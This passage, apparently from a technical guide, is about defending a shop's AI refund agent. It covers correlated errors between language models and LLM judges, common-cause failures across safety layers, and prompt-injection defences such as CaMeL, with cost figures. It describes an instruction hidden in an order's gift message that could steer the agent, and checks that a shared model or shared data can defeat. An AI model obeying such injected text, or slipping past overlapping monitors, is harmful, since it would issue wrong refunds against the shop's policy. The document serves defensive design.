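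The experiment covered only one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it doesn't work. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misrepresented what they had done.

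Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failures when the required reliability is extremely high. Suppose the shop has two checks that each miss one wrong refund in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both checks miss the same wrong refund one time in a million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the shop would need to test about three million wrong refunds without a joint miss.

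The shop's three layers avoid much of this problem because they do different jobs. Knight and Leveson's result applies more directly to two layers that do the same job, such as two validators that different programmers wrote from the same policy. If the policy is unclear about when the 30 days begin, both programmers may choose the same wrong date.

### Errors that language models share

A second model that judges the first also overlaps with it, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers and found that they often agreed even when both were wrong. This was more common among models with shared characteristics and among more accurate models. On one set of questions, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

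*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a majority vote among models improves accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

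The overlap extends beyond multiple-choice questions to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. GPT-4o is an old model, but better models may not reduce the overlap, since the 2025 study found more of it among accurate models.

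None of these studies tested a judge that approves an agent's actions, so they are only indirect evidence. Judging may be easier than answering, particularly if the judge gets a narrow question and the refund service's record. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a measure a team could use to compare candidates. Each model answers every question several times. The measure takes all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong and gives the share in which both are wrong in the same way.

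The shop can run a simpler test on its email judge. It collects 20 emails in which employees promised too much and 20 in which the agent did. Suppose the judge misses 2 of the employees' emails and 8 of the agent's (invented figures). The judge then probably shares some of the agent's errors, and the shop should try a judge from another company. If it keeps this judge, it should plan for a miss rate of 8 in 20, because the judge will be checking the agent's emails.

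### Common causes in the refund agent

A shared model is one example of a common cause, a single fault that makes several layers fail together. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers don't rely on chance to avoid such faults but search for them systematically. The shop can start by listing what each layer depends on:

| Layer | Source of its facts | What decides | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
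| Validator | Order database | Code | Refund service |
| State machine | Order database, receipts | Code | Harness |
| Schema | Agent's message | Code | Harness |
| Email judge | Refund service's record | Language model | Harness |
| $200 payment limit | Payment request | Code | Payment company |

If two layers share a specific entry, the shop should ask what would happen if it failed.

If the agent misunderstands a complaint, a judge that uses the same model may misunderstand it too. Using a different model for the judge helps somewhat, but a fact from the database or the customer's own click on a button helps more, because neither comes from a language model.

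Layers that rely on the same data can fail together. Suppose the courier's system sends the wrong delivery date, so a kettle that arrived 41 days ago appears to have arrived 12 days ago. The validator allows the refund, and the state machine marks the order as eligible. For a larger refund, the supervisor would see the same wrong date. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes this weakness in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, when every layer bases its verdict on the same documents. The shop can check the delivery date against the warehouse's dispatch date. If the kettle left the warehouse 44 days ago, a delivery 12 days ago would mean 32 days in transit, so an employee should look into it.

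If a forgotten script still has the old payment key, its payments skip every check in the refund service, and only the payment company's limit still applies. Adding a fifth rule to the service wouldn't help, just as a second check on the same route added no coverage in guardscope's tests.

The shop can test for common causes of failure by breaking one shared part at a time in its test environment. It might give a test order a false delivery date, request a refund and count how many layers flag the request. If none do, the shop's only safeguard against that fault is the accuracy of the date.

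### Redesigning the agent instead

Every layer so far acts after the model has read the text it receives. The alternative is to redesign the agent so that untrusted text can't determine its actions. Wen and colleagues describe CaMeL, a well-known design of this kind, in which a trusted model plans the actions and a second model, which can't run tools, reads the untrusted content. Only structured summaries that pass a policy check go back to the planner.

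In a refund agent built this way, the planner would decide to verify the customer, look up her order and request the refund. The second model would read the order, including the gift message. An instruction hidden in that message might distort a value in the summary, but it couldn't add a step to the plan.

The argument for redesign is that it doesn't depend on recognizing each bad action. The validator lets through any refund that passes every rule, even if an injected instruction led to it. Separation can keep that instruction from reaching the part of the system that chooses actions.

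The argument against it is the cost. Wen and colleagues compared several designs on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini:

| Design | Injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% | 0.82 million |
| Progent (rules for tool calls) | 7.2% | 63.4% | 2.60 million |
| AgentSys (isolation and checks) | 0.8% | 64.4% | 3.25 million |
| CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% | 6.09 million |

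CaMeL stopped every injection, but it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent and used more than seven times as many tokens. These figures come from the paper that introduced AgentSys, the system with the best balance in the table, and the tests used one small, old model. A stronger model might complete many more tasks under CaMeL. AgentSys's result suggests that separation doesn't have to make an agent less useful, although AgentSys also replaces much of the agent's structure and used four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

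Adding layers also has drawbacks. Progent barely affected ordinary tasks here but tripled token use. In Fokou's system, the strictest setting stopped all 280 attacks but also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifiers and the language model each typically took about two seconds per decision. Every further layer also adds false blocks and needs maintenance.

For the shop, the choice depends on what causes its wrong runs. If all 50 were the agent's own mistakes, separating untrusted data would prevent few of them, because an agent can misjudge the 30-day limit without any hidden instruction. After a redesign, the shop would still need its validator for the delivery date and its schema for the order update.

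The shop can also apply the main idea of separation by changing one function, the order lookup. It currently returns the whole record, including the gift message, which the agent doesn't need for a refund. If it returned only the order number, product, price, delivery date and earlier refunds, with a fixed type for each field, a stranger's gift message would no longer reach the model. The customer's own messages still would, because the agent has to read her complaint.

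A redesign makes more sense for an agent that has to read strangers' text and can also do serious damage, such as an assistant that opens incoming emails and pays the attached invoices. An attacker can keep sending that assistant new emails until one gets past the checks.
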